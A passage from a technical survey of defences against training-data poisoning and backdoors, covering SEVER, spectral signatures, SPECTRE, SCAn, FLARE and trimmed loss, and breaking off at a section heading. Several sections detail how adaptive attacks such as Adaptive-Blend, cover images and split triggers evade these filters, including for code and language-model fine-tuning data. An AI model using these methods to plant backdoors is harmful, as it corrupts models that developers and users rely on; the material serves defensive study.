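They tested the clustering filter against one of the coordinated attacks from the five-filter study. On synthetic data, the neighbour and loss filters had F1 scores below 0.1, where 1 means a filter removes all the poison and nothing else. The clustering filter generally identified the poison better than the sphere or slab, and it preserved more accuracy on three real datasets at poisoning rates of 4% to 10%.

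These results are encouraging but limited. The real datasets had between 16 and 112 features, compared with 5,116 for Enron. The filter must be given the number of poisons, which it uses to set the size of the main cluster. The attack was not adaptive, because its designers had not tried to evade clustering. Ding and colleagues prove that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data if the poison keeps a minimum distance from the clean region and the clean data is dense enough. But an attacker need not keep that distance, and the amount of clean data required grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the data varies.

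Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, look for isolated points among the gradients rather than the inputs. They cite the success of tightly placed poison as a weakness of filters that use distances between inputs.

### An informed attacker and a linear model

The attacker in the five-filter test knew the clean training data, the test set, the training procedure and the filters. Few real attackers would know all of this. Koh and colleagues relaxed part of the assumption by changing the training procedure without telling the attacker. When the defender made a single pass over the data or used a different loss function, the poison still worked against four of the filters. But the loss filter removed much of the damage, because its scores depend on details of the model that the attacker had guessed wrongly. Koh and colleagues did not test an attacker who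 also had to guess the clean data.

All the models in the test were linear, and the attacks assume that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss. Training a neural network does not guarantee this. Poison that ruins a network trained from one random starting point may fail with another, so Koh and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on neural networks.

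## SEVER: finding poison in the main direction of gradient variation

Poisoned points that each look ordinary can still pull a model in the same direction. This shared pull is measurable because points that shift an average together also raise the variance along the direction of the shift. SEVER (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to filter training data. It trains a model, finds the direction in which the per-example gradients vary most, and removes the points whose gradients lie furthest out along it.

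### How a shared shift adds variance

Suppose a share ε of the points lies at a distance δ from the clean average, all in the same direction. The overall average moves by εδ, and the variance along that direction rises by ε(1 − ε)δ². An attacker with less poison must place it further out to move the average by the same amount, which adds more variance. For example, to move the average by 0.5, 10% poison needs δ = 5 and adds 2.25 to the variance, while 1% poison needs δ = 50 and adds about 25.

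Suppose there are 5,000 gradients, each with 500 coordinates that vary independently with a variance of 1. An attacker shifts 10% of the gradients by 5 in one direction. The clean gradients have lengths of about 22.4 ± 0.7, and the poisoned ones typically have a length of 22.9. Removing the longest 10% would catch only about a quarter of the poisoned gradients.

Along the direction of the shift, the variance is about 3.25. Even clean data appears to vary more in some directions than in others, because the sample is finite. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) gives a bound on this sampling noise. Without the bound's safety margin, the largest clean variance here is about (1 + √(500/5,000))² ≈ 1.7, well below 3.25. The squared distance from the overall mean along the shift direction averages about 21 for poisoned gradients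 and 1.3 for clean ones. Filtering out gradients with a squared distance above 9 would remove about 93% of the poison and 0.6% of the clean data.

Statisticians developed this kind of filter to estimate averages from corrupted data. The version in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) first finds the direction of largest variance. If that variance is below a threshold, the filter returns the ordinary average. Otherwise it discards the points that lie too far out along that direction and starts again. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that this makes progress because, when the variance is too large, one can pick out a set of extreme points that are mostly outliers.

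The gain over older robust averages is large in high dimensions. In the earlier example with 784 coordinates, poison equal to 3% of a class moved the coordinate-wise median by about 1.05. If the same amount of poison can add at most 1 to the variance in any direction, it can move the ordinary average by at most about 0.17.

### From averages to gradients

Training stops where the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero. If the clean gradients do not average to zero there, the poisoned gradients must cancel them. With 1% poison, the average poisoned gradient must be 99 times as long as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. The further the poison has moved the model from where the clean data would put it, the larger these opposing averages tend to be.

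Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into a loop:

1. Train a model on the current data, which gives parameters θ.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each point's loss at θ, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Put the results in a matrix with one row per point and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the unit vector along which the rows have the largest total squared projection.
4. Give each point the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)².
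5. Remove some of the highest scorers and return to step 1, until the filter removes nothing.

This score can detect tight groups of poisoned points that loss filters miss. With the hinge loss, a point's gradient is as large at a loss of 0.01 as at a loss of 10, so a poisoned point can stand out by its gradient even when its loss is low. Tran and colleagues apply the same score to a network's features instead of its gradients.

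### Random and fixed thresholds

The theoretical version of the filter needs a bound σ² on the variance of clean gradients in any direction. If the average score is below a constant multiple of σ², the filter stops. Otherwise it draws a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, and removes every point at or above it. A point's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score. In the example, the poisons are 10% of the gradients but account for about 65% of the total score, so a round removes about 190 poisons and 100 clean points on average.

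A well-placed fixed cut-off would do better there, but the random threshold works for any arrangement of the poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that poisoned points account for at least half of the total score until the filter reaches its stopping level. If the poisoned points have moved the average a lot, they must lie much further from it than the clean points do, because there are fewer of them. If the average has barely moved, the bound σ² keeps the clean points' scores small, so most of the excess must come from poisoned points. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, though an unlucky draw can discard a lot of clean data.

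The SEVER experiments used a simpler filter, which removes a fixed fraction of the points in each of a fixed number of rounds. It needs no σ, but like any percentile threshold it relies on a guess at the poisoning rate, and the theorem does not cover it.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that at least a 1 − ε fraction of the data consists of good points whose gradients meet two conditions at every possible θ. Their variance must be at most σ² in every direction, and their average must lie within σ√ε of the gradient of the true loss. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters from which no small step reduces the true loss at a rate above γ + O(σ√ε). The term γ measures how far ordinary training stops short of an exact critical point, where no small step reduces the training loss.

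The √ε comes from the variance formula. Poison that moves the average gradient by m adds roughly m²/ε to the variance, so if the filter allows an excess of about σ², m can reach only about σ√ε. Splitting the poison among several directions does not help the attacker, because the combined shift shrinks along with the variance in each direction.

Unlike with the distance filters, this error does not grow with the number of dimensions, although the amount of data the defender needs does depend on it. In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in SEVER's original data requirement and derived a larger one, which can be infinite if individual gradients are unbounded. For convex losses, they designed an algorithm that needs only about d/ε examples and makes weaker assumptions about individual points. It estimates the gradient robustly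 at every training step instead of filtering after training. Its error from poison is still proportional to σ√ε, and they prove that no method can improve on its overall error by more than logarithmic factors under the same variance assumption.

The theorem guarantees little for real models. For a support vector machine with suitably spread inputs, it bounds the extra hinge loss by O(ε^¼). At 1% poison, ε^¼ is 0.32, which the bound multiplies by an unstated constant. The proof also lets the filter remove up to eleven times as many points as the attacker poisoned, but requires two-thirds of the data to remain. With those constants, it covers poisoning rates only up to about 3%. For a neural network, a critical point of the loss may still be a bad model.

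### Tests on spam and drug data

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with filters that use distance from the mean, loss, gradient length, or distance from the average gradient. They also tried RANSAC, which fits models to random subsamples and keeps the best one. Every filter removed the same number of points, and the defender knew the poisoning rate.

The Enron spam experiments tested a support vector machine against 96 variations of Koh and colleagues' attack at each poisoning rate. The error without poison was 3%. At 1% poison, the worst attack on SEVER raised it to 7.34%, while the worst cases for the other methods ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. No single attack defeated all the other methods, so a defender who happened to choose the right method could do well against a particular attack, but only SEVER did well consistently. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions and a clean error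 of 5.8%, some attacks pushed the loss filter's error above 30% with 1.5% poison. SEVER's error stayed at or below 9.05% under every attack, at poisoning rates up to 3%.

The drug dataset has 3,084 training compounds described by 410 numbers, and the task is to predict a measure of protein activity. The model was ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, and the attack was designed to make it predict zero for everything. At θ = 0, the clean gradients add up to −Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs and y the measured values. The attacker adds n′ poisoned points, each with the input Xᵀy/(αn′) and the value −β. Their gradients add up to (β/α)Xᵀy, which cancels the clean total when α = β. The researchers then varied α and β to evade the other filters, which gave the poison scores well inside the normal range. But the poisoned gradients all point the same way, so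 SEVER gave them very high scores.

With 10% poison, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, modestly better than the best alternative at 1.51. The other methods ranged up to 2.33, and the error on clean data was 1.23. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed clean points, which left the poison with a larger share of the data. Below about 5.5% poison, SEVER had no clear advantage. At low rates, every method had an error below the error on clean data, apparently because the original data contained a few natural outliers.

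It is less clear how well SEVER would resist an adaptive attack. For the drug data, the researchers also chose α and β to harm SEVER as much as possible, and its error remained fairly low, but that attacker could adjust only two numbers. For the spam test, they picked the most damaging of many attacks generated with Koh and colleagues' method to beat other filters. An attacker who optimised directly against the gradient score might do more damage.

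### Poisons that appear only after others are gone

At 3% poison on Enron, SEVER's worst error was 13.53%. The error never exceeded 7% in 42 of 48 attacks. The researchers examined the other six and found that the filter had stopped too early.

A point with zero hinge loss has zero gradient. Suppose an attacker plants two groups of poison, A and B, and group A moves the boundary so far that the model fits group B with zero hinge loss. In the first round only group A has large gradients, and the filter removes it. The boundary then moves back, and the model misclassifies group B, which now has large gradients and starts to shift the boundary. Another round would expose group B, but a defender who stops after the first deploys a model that group B has damaged.

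Diakonikolas and colleagues reran the six attacks with three rounds instead of two, removing fewer points per round to compensate. The error fell to at most 7.4% for every attack. But they chose the third round after seeing the test errors, and a defender without trusted test data would not know how many rounds to run. The theory's stopping rule avoids this guess by continuing until the variance is low enough, but it requires knowing σ.

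### Setting the variance threshold with little data

Filtering can make an estimate worse than leaving the poison in if the stopping threshold ignores sampling noise. A common implementation of the filter for averages is designed for clean data with a variance of 1 in every direction, and it stops when the largest variance falls below 1 + 3ε·ln(1/ε), which is 1.69 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Anderson and Phillips ran it on 500 points in 500 dimensions, where sampling noise alone brings the largest variance of clean data to about 4. The filter kept discarding points, and its estimate ended up 13.5 from the true average, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary average with the poison included.

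They replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², where n is the number of points and d the number of dimensions. The error fell to 1.07, about what averaging only the clean points would give. They also corrected the threshold for quantum entropy scoring, which scores points along all directions at once and gives more weight to directions with more variance. With the corrected threshold, its error was 1.04.

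When the defender must estimate the clean variance, Anderson and Phillips consider an underestimate potentially more harmful than an overestimate, because even clean data may then never meet the threshold, and the filter would keep removing points. SEVER's fixed-fraction version avoids this by stopping after a set number of rounds.

Other work extends the variance filter beyond a single fixed dataset. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) adapts SEVER's filter and proof to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions bring. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) studies training spread over many machines, some of which may send false gradients. It combines the machines' gradients using a variant called the Covariance-Agnostic Filter. Its error bound depends on the largest variance in any one direction rather than the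 total variance over all directions, which can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √d.

### Natural variation and rare groups

SEVER works best when clean gradients vary by similar amounts in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often varies a lot in a few directions and only a little in many others. If the clean gradients in the running example had a variance of 9 along some unrelated direction, the top singular vector would point along that direction instead of the poison's, where the variance is only 3.25. Removing the top 10% would then catch about 10% of the poison, no better than chance. The theorem would still hold, but σ would be 3 rather than 1, so the attacker could do three times as much damage.

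A rare clean group can look exactly like poison. If 10% of the clean gradients lay 5 units out in one direction, they would produce the same variance of 3.25, and SEVER would remove them. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for another gradient filter, developed by Yang and colleagues. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 55% to 41% when the filter removed rare clean examples along with the poison.

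An attacker can also target such a group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports attacks on small clusters of similar face photographs, against a classifier that used features from a pretrained network. With twice as many poisons as clean photographs in the group, SEVER reduced the drop in accuracy on the worst-hit group from 48 points to 17, and on three others from 24–31 points to 17–18. With half as many poisons as clean photographs, it removed nearly all the damage in some groups and none in another. These figures overstate the defence's effectiveness, because the researchers gave it the exact number of poisons.

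If poison outnumbers the clean points in a group, the model may learn the poisoned label there, and the clean points then have the large gradients. In a small synthetic example with 20 clean points and 30 poisons in one group, a loss filter removed the clean points and made the damage worse, and SEVER gave similar results.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, attacked linear classifiers required to have equal true positive rates for men and women. With 10% poison in census data, accuracy with SEVER fell from 81.2% to about 77%. When the attacker labelled all the poison as male, the unfiltered classifier was more accurate than with SEVER, at 79.3%, but much less fair. Their defence computes a main direction of the inputs within each combination of class and sex, then tests on clean validation data whether removing the points at either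 end helps. It was more robust than the earlier defences they tested, but it needs the clean data and the group labels.

### Neural networks

Diakonikolas and colleagues state their theorem for a class of models that includes neural networks, but they tested SEVER only on linear models. Clean gradients in a deep network vary mostly along a few directions. *DOME* (2025) describes a training method that removes these directions from the gradients, which takes away most of the gradients' length without harming learning. In a deep network, the variation that dominates SEVER's score may therefore have nothing to do with poison.

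SEVER has only partly helped in tests on neural networks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes an attack in which the attacker first chooses damaged parameters, then designs poisons whose gradients cancel the clean gradients at those parameters. The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. In the last two columns, the attacker kept the poison within the range of values found in clean images.

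| Model | Any values, no filter | Any values, SEVER | Clean range, no filter | Clean range, SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

SEVER recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy when the poisoned data could take any values, and less than a third when it stayed within the range of the clean data. With 10% poison and no limit on the values, logistic regression lost 63.8 points of accuracy without a filter and 59.8 with SEVER.

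Clean-label poison caused an even smaller loss of accuracy for SEVER to recover. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), an attack with 3% poison produced images that look like ordinary digits and lowered the accuracy of a three-layer network by 1.50 points and of a convolutional network by 1.11 points. SEVER reduced these losses to 1.32 and 0.98 points. The paper calls SEVER potentially a good defence against the attack, but SEVER left nearly nine-tenths of the damage on both networks. Filters based on loss and on each point's estimated influence had almost no effect.

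*GradSentry* (2026) also uses gradients to filter fine-tuning data for language models, but it scores each example without comparing it to the others. An example's gradient for a layer of weights is a matrix, and the score is the entropy of that matrix's singular values, which measures how evenly the gradient spreads over its directions. In tests at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, the filter removed every poisoned example. At rates of 5% or less, its average F1 score was 82%, which means roughly three in ten of the examples it removed were clean. Above 50% poison, the F1 score was 99%, while SEVER has no guarantee at those rates because its theory requires most of the data to be clean.

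## Detecting poison in a network's learned features

SEVER and similar methods are designed for poison that raises the error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor does not do. When Tran and colleagues tried such methods on backdoored images, they could not reliably find the poison. They had more success using the features of a trained network.

Suppose a network has learned to label aeroplanes as birds whenever one particular pixel is grey. Something inside the network must respond to that pixel, because nothing else in the picture suggests a bird. Training strengthens the response because the pixel predicts the label well. One changed pixel is hard to notice in the raw image, where photographs ordinarily differ by much more, but in the later layers the response to it can be one of the largest differences between a poisoned point and clean points with the same label.

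### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that the network gives clean and poisoned points the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean speed-limit sign from the features of speed-limit signs. It labels a poisoned stop sign from the features of stop signs plus the trigger. Their filter looks for these two groups within each class:

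1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record every training point's features in the last hidden layer.
2. Separate the points by class and compress the features to 10 dimensions.
3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

On MNIST digits with 10% poison in each class, step 3 put 99.97% of the points in the right cluster. The same procedure on raw pixels clustered 58.6% correctly.

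Step 4 is harder, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues expected clean classes to split roughly in half and poisoned ones unevenly, but some clean classes split 70/30, almost the same as the 71/29 split of a class of traffic warning signs with 30% poison. They also tried the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. The warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, while some clean classes elsewhere reached 0.11.

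The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how the new network labels it. Most points in a clean cluster keep their label, while most in a poisoned cluster get the label of the class the images came from. Chen and colleagues divide the number of points that keep their label by the number given the most common other label, and treat a ratio below 1 as poison. Clean clusters scored at least 3.5 and poisoned ones at most 0.13. Each check requires another round of training.

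The retraining test also suggests the true labels of the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues gave the examples those labels instead of deleting them, then continued training the poisoned network. On MNIST this removed the backdoor in 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues score each point by its squared projection onto the top singular vector of its class's centred features. SEVER applies the same score to gradients. The features can come from any of several late layers, though in their network the second-to-last block worked best on average.

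With 500 poisoned images added to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, the filter missed between 0 and 7 of them, depending on the attack. After retraining, the attack success rate was close to that of a network trained on clean data. The filter usually did as well with 250 poisoned images, but in one case it missed 57.

Fewer poisons are harder to find because a small group adds little variance, so another direction may easily outrank the one that separates it from the clean data. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let σ² bound the variance of both the clean and the poisoned features in every direction. In theory, the top direction is certain to separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart at 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart at 1%, though the filter can succeed at smaller distances.

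The calculation can also be applied to data other than images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code. All the attacks tested there could reach a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### SPECTRE

Like SEVER, spectral signatures can miss poison when clean data naturally varies more in some directions than in others. In the earlier example, an irrelevant direction with a variance of 9 hid the poison's direction, which had a variance of 3.25.

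*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the irrelevant direction shrinks from 9 to 1, so the poison's 3.25 becomes the largest. The rescaling must use the covariance of the clean data alone, because using the covariance of all the data would also set the variance along the poison's direction to 1 and erase the signal.

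SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with a robust estimator. This needs far more data than the defender has, since a class of 5,000 images has features with 4,096 dimensions. The full procedure for a class is:

1. Project the features onto their top k singular directions.
2. Robustly estimate the mean and covariance of the clean points, and whiten all the points with them.
3. Compute each point's quantum entropy score, which favours directions with more variance.
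4. Remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisons.

If k is too small, the projection can lose the poison's direction, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. No fixed k worked for every attack. SPECTRE runs the filter for each candidate k, whitens all the points using the points the filter kept, and chooses the k that gives the highest average score. Comparing this average across classes also identified the class under attack in every test where the attack success rate was above 33%.

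SPECTRE's gain is clearest with few poisons. Hayase and colleagues put 125 single-pixel poisons into CIFAR-10, which gave the attacker a success rate of 62.7%. Filtering with spectral signatures raised this to 83.4%, because it removed clean images and left the poison with a larger share of the class. SPECTRE removed 124 of the 125 poisons and reduced the success rate to zero. It removed 51 when the researchers whitened with the ordinary covariance and none when they left out whitening.

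SPECTRE, as Hayase and colleagues describe it, uses only the poisoned dataset and an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, although Gao and colleagues list it among the filters that need clean data.

### SCAn

Activation clustering and spectral signatures use only the points within one class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that makes the poisoned and clean points in a class hard to tell apart. Its trigger works only on images from one source class. To teach the network this rule, the attacker adds ordinary backdoor poisons from the source class, plus "cover" images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with the content of the image. On German traffic signs, with 2% poisons and 0.1% cover images, the attack worked on 97% of triggered images from the source class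 and 12% of those from other classes.

The defence SCAn compares classes with one another. It assumes that an image's features are the sum of a vector for its class and a variation, such as lighting or pose, and that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. Under this assumption, the features of a clean class have one centre, while those of a poisoned class have two, with the same spread around each.

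SCAn first estimates the covariance S of the variation from a clean reference set. Within each class, it assigns points to two groups at random, computes the groups' centres, reassigns the points using the boundary that best separates the centres, and repeats until the groups settle. It then computes

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where r is a point's feature vector, μ is the centre of the whole class and μⱼ is the centre of the point's group. J measures how much better two centres fit the class than one.

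Two centres always fit at least slightly better than one. For 100 clean points in one dimension with a variance of 1, splitting at the mean gives a J of about 64. If 10 of the 100 are poisons centred 5 units away from the rest, separating the two groups gives a J of about 225. SCAn therefore adjusts J for its expected size and reports a class only if the result is extreme compared with the other classes.

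Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 infected networks on the traffic signs, with different triggers and target classes. At a threshold that detected 95% of the infected classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the clean classes, while activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5%. Against ordinary backdoors, neither method wrongly flagged any clean classes. These rates are percentages of classes, not training points, so they can't be compared with the detection rates of the other filters.

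In one test, a clean reference set the size of 0.3% of the dataset was enough. In another, SCAn still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

### FLARE

All four filters so far look for a group of poisons within a class, usually in one late layer. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that this fails for two types of attack. In an all-to-all attack, the poisons from each class carry the label of the next class. In an untargeted attack, they carry random labels. In both, the network can't simply associate the trigger with one class. When an all-to-all attack used a small patch as the trigger, clean and poisoned points separated in the early and middle layers but much less in the deeper ones.

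FLARE builds a representation of each training point from all the network's layers. A convolutional layer produces many grids of values, called feature maps, and a normalisation step stores the typical mean and variance of each map. FLARE uses this mean and variance to convert every value into a probability density, and keeps the lowest density in each map, which belongs to the most unusual value. The representation is the list of these minimums.

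FLARE then compresses the representations and clusters the whole dataset at once. The clustering algorithm gradually raises the density that points need to count as connected, and records the density at which each cluster appears and the density at which it breaks up. Hou and colleagues call the range between these two densities the cluster's stability. FLARE divides the data into two main clusters and removes the more stable one, on the assumption that poisoned images stay together because they share a trigger, while clean images are more varied.

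Clean images can also form tight clusters by class, particularly in the last layers. FLARE drops layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger cluster is stable enough. Against an attack that slightly warps images, this step reduced the share of clean data discarded from 20.15% to zero.

Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. FLARE detected between 80.5% and 100% of the poison, and over 95% in all but one attack. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.27%. Activation clustering found over 90% of the poison in six of the eight attacks with a single target class and none in the other two. In the 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks, it never found more than 0.66% of the poison, and it discarded about 10% of the clean images.

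The results depend on the stability threshold that determines when to stop dropping layers. Settings from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well against all five attacks the researchers used to check it. At 0.04, the false positive rate for a clean-label attack jumped to 33.89%. A defender with an unfamiliar dataset would have no poisoned examples for tuning the threshold.

### Do poisoned and clean features always separate?

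All these filters assume that the network represents poisoned and clean points differently enough for an algorithm to tell them apart without labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that some assumption is unavoidable because detecting backdoor examples is ill-defined without one. However, an attacker may be able to break the assumption these filters make.

Early results suggested that poisoned images do not always separate from clean ones in a network's learned features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes correctly labelled poisons whose images do not show the trigger. The researchers told the spectral filter which class contained 100 of these poisons among 800 images, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisons. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), gives the single-pixel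 trigger on CIFAR-10 as another case where the features separate poorly. Hayase and colleagues' tests of clustering support this. Even when they told the defender which of the two clusters to remove images from, 500 single-pixel poisons still gave an 82% attack success rate after retraining.

The most direct test came from Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, who designed poisons to mix with clean points in feature space. Many earlier attacks with this aim required control over training, but theirs, like Tang and colleagues', works only through the data. It has two parts:

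- **Correctly labelled trigger images.** The attacker adds the trigger to images from every class but gives only some of them the target label. The rest keep their true labels, as in Tang and colleagues' attack. A network that relied on the trigger alone would get those wrong, so it learns a weaker response to the trigger and mixes it with the image's content.
- **Weak and varied triggers.** This weaker response would also make the backdoor less effective. The attacker compensates by using faint, partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger on test inputs. In the version called Adaptive-Blend, each training image gets a random half of the 16 pieces of a faint overlaid picture. Because the pieces differ, the poisons are also less likely to form one cluster.

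The table shows the share of poison removed from CIFAR-10 when each attack used 150 mislabelled poisons. Adaptive-Patch, the second version, uses small patches instead of an overlaid picture. The last column shows how much clean data was removed from an unpoisoned dataset.

| Filter | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch | No poison: clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
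| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

After filtering and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded at least 62% of the time and Adaptive-Patch at least 93%. SPECTRE's near-perfect record on ordinary attacks therefore did not predict how it would do against an attacker who expected it. The weaker filters failed even against ordinary attacks. SCAn missed every poisoned sample in the ordinary blended attack, although Tang and colleagues had found it robust to a similar one in their tests.

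Mixing the features weakens the backdoor. Without a defence, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89% for ordinary blending. Increasing the number of correctly labelled images hid the poison better but weakened the backdoor further. With 450 of them, the success rate fell to 56.5%, again without a defence.

Both parts of the attack matter. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. Using fewer poisons was not enough to evade detection either, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the 50 poisons in an ordinary blended attack. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled poisons approached 1,000, or 2% of CIFAR-10.

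Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against Adaptive-Patch and reported a detection rate of 92.1% with 1.05% false positives. But they used a poisoning rate of 10%, over thirty times the 0.3% at which Qi and colleagues evaded the other filters. Their tests of lower rates used other attacks and went no lower than 2%. FLARE may well be harder to evade than the other filters, since the attacker has to hide the poison in every layer, but a test at 10% is too easy to show this.

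Qi and colleagues greatly reduced the difference between the features of poisoned and clean samples but did not eliminate it. They could still detect it by fitting a linear boundary using knowledge of which samples were poisoned. The features therefore retained some evidence of the poison that filters without this knowledge had failed to use.

Clean data can also appear to form separate clusters. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. Sets that mixed images carrying these triggers with clean images had silhouette scores that overlapped with those of entirely clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher, so a high score is weak evidence of an attack.

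### Unknown poisoning rates and clean datasets

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both require a rough estimate of the number of poisoned examples. Both remove 1.5 times that number, so they discard some clean data even when the estimate is right. SPECTRE discards much less because it removes examples only from the suspected class, while spectral signatures removes them from every class.

Both filters always remove some images, even when none are poisoned. In Qi and colleagues' test on clean data, the same rules remove the 15% and 1.5% shown in the table when the guess is 500 poisoned images. Losing 15% of the images lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%.

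Activation clustering and SCAn can, at least in principle, leave a clean dataset untouched, and both did so in Qi and colleagues' tests. But Hou and colleagues found that activation clustering removed 7.31% of the same clean dataset, so the result may depend on the implementation. FLARE always labels one of its two clusters as poison. It removed only 0.01% of clean CIFAR-10, where that cluster was tiny, but 2.89% of clean Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are more varied.

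### Several attacks and small clean groups

An attacker can weaken these filters by splitting the poison among several triggers. Hayase and colleagues split 500 poisoned images between two single-pixel triggers and used both triggers together at test time. Spectral signatures reduced the attack success rate only from 98.7% to 91.4%, whereas SPECTRE reduced it to zero. However, all the poisoned images had the same target class. SPECTRE as described cleans only one class, so if an attacker targeted two, one backdoor would probably survive unless the defender repeated the procedure.

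Attacks on many classes cause a different problem for SCAn, because it looks for classes that are unusual compared with the rest. With a clean reference set equal to 1% of the traffic sign data, it began to miss infected classes once there were eight triggers with different targets. Detecting attacks on 21 of the 43 classes required a reference set equal to 18% of the data. When more than half the classes are infected, the comparison no longer makes sense, although in a test on photographs an attack that broad also reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.3% to 71.1%.

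The opposite error is to mistake a small clean group for poison. Tran and colleagues combined cats and dogs into a single class of pets and still removed nearly all the poison. Chen and colleagues had similar success after merging the digits 7, 8 and 9. These results are reassuring only for subgroups that make up a substantial part of their class. A rare kind of road sign or an unusual breed of dog could form a cluster as small as the poison.

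Chen and colleagues' retraining test helps only if the new network can recognise the group without having trained on it. If the rare signs resemble another class, the network may assign them to that class and make them look mislabelled. Chen and colleagues suggest showing a person a summary of each suspect cluster. They listed the main topics of a cluster of 479 reviews from a set of negative film reviews, and the words included "good", "fun" and a truncated form of "travelerthehorse", the signature that served as the trigger. For pictures, the summary can be an averaged image, though a faint trigger on correctly labelled images would be much harder to notice.

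Most of these filters also need data divided into classes. Gao and colleagues point out that such filters can't be used for tasks like regression, where the network predicts a number and there is no group of points with the same label to compare.

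## Removing points the model fits badly: trimmed loss and small-loss selection

A regression model has no classes to compare, but like any trained model it has a loss for each training point. Filters based on loss assume that a model trained mostly on clean data will fit the poison badly. However, the model has usually trained on the poison too, so a poisoned point's loss depends on how much the model has already shifted to fit that point.

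### Trimmed loss

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total loss over all n training points. Trimmed loss training also chooses which points to count. The defender sets a share α to keep, and the method looks for the parameters θ and the set S of αn points that together minimise

Σ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the points i in S,

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of point i.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, trace the idea to least trimmed squares, a method for linear regression that the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. With enough data, it can tolerate corruption in almost half the points. Finding the exact minimum is hard, though, because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 points out of 100. Practical methods alternate between the two choices instead:

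1. Fit the model to all the points, or to a random subset.
2. Compute every point's loss and keep the αn points with the smallest losses.
3. Refit the model to those points and return to step 2, until the loss on the kept points stops falling.

Step 2 finds the best set for the current parameters, and step 3 finds the best parameters for the current set. If the fit in step 3 is exact, neither step can raise the trimmed loss. There are finitely many sets, so the procedure must stop. But it can stop at a poor solution, where changing the set alone or the parameters alone brings no improvement.

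### Five points and a line

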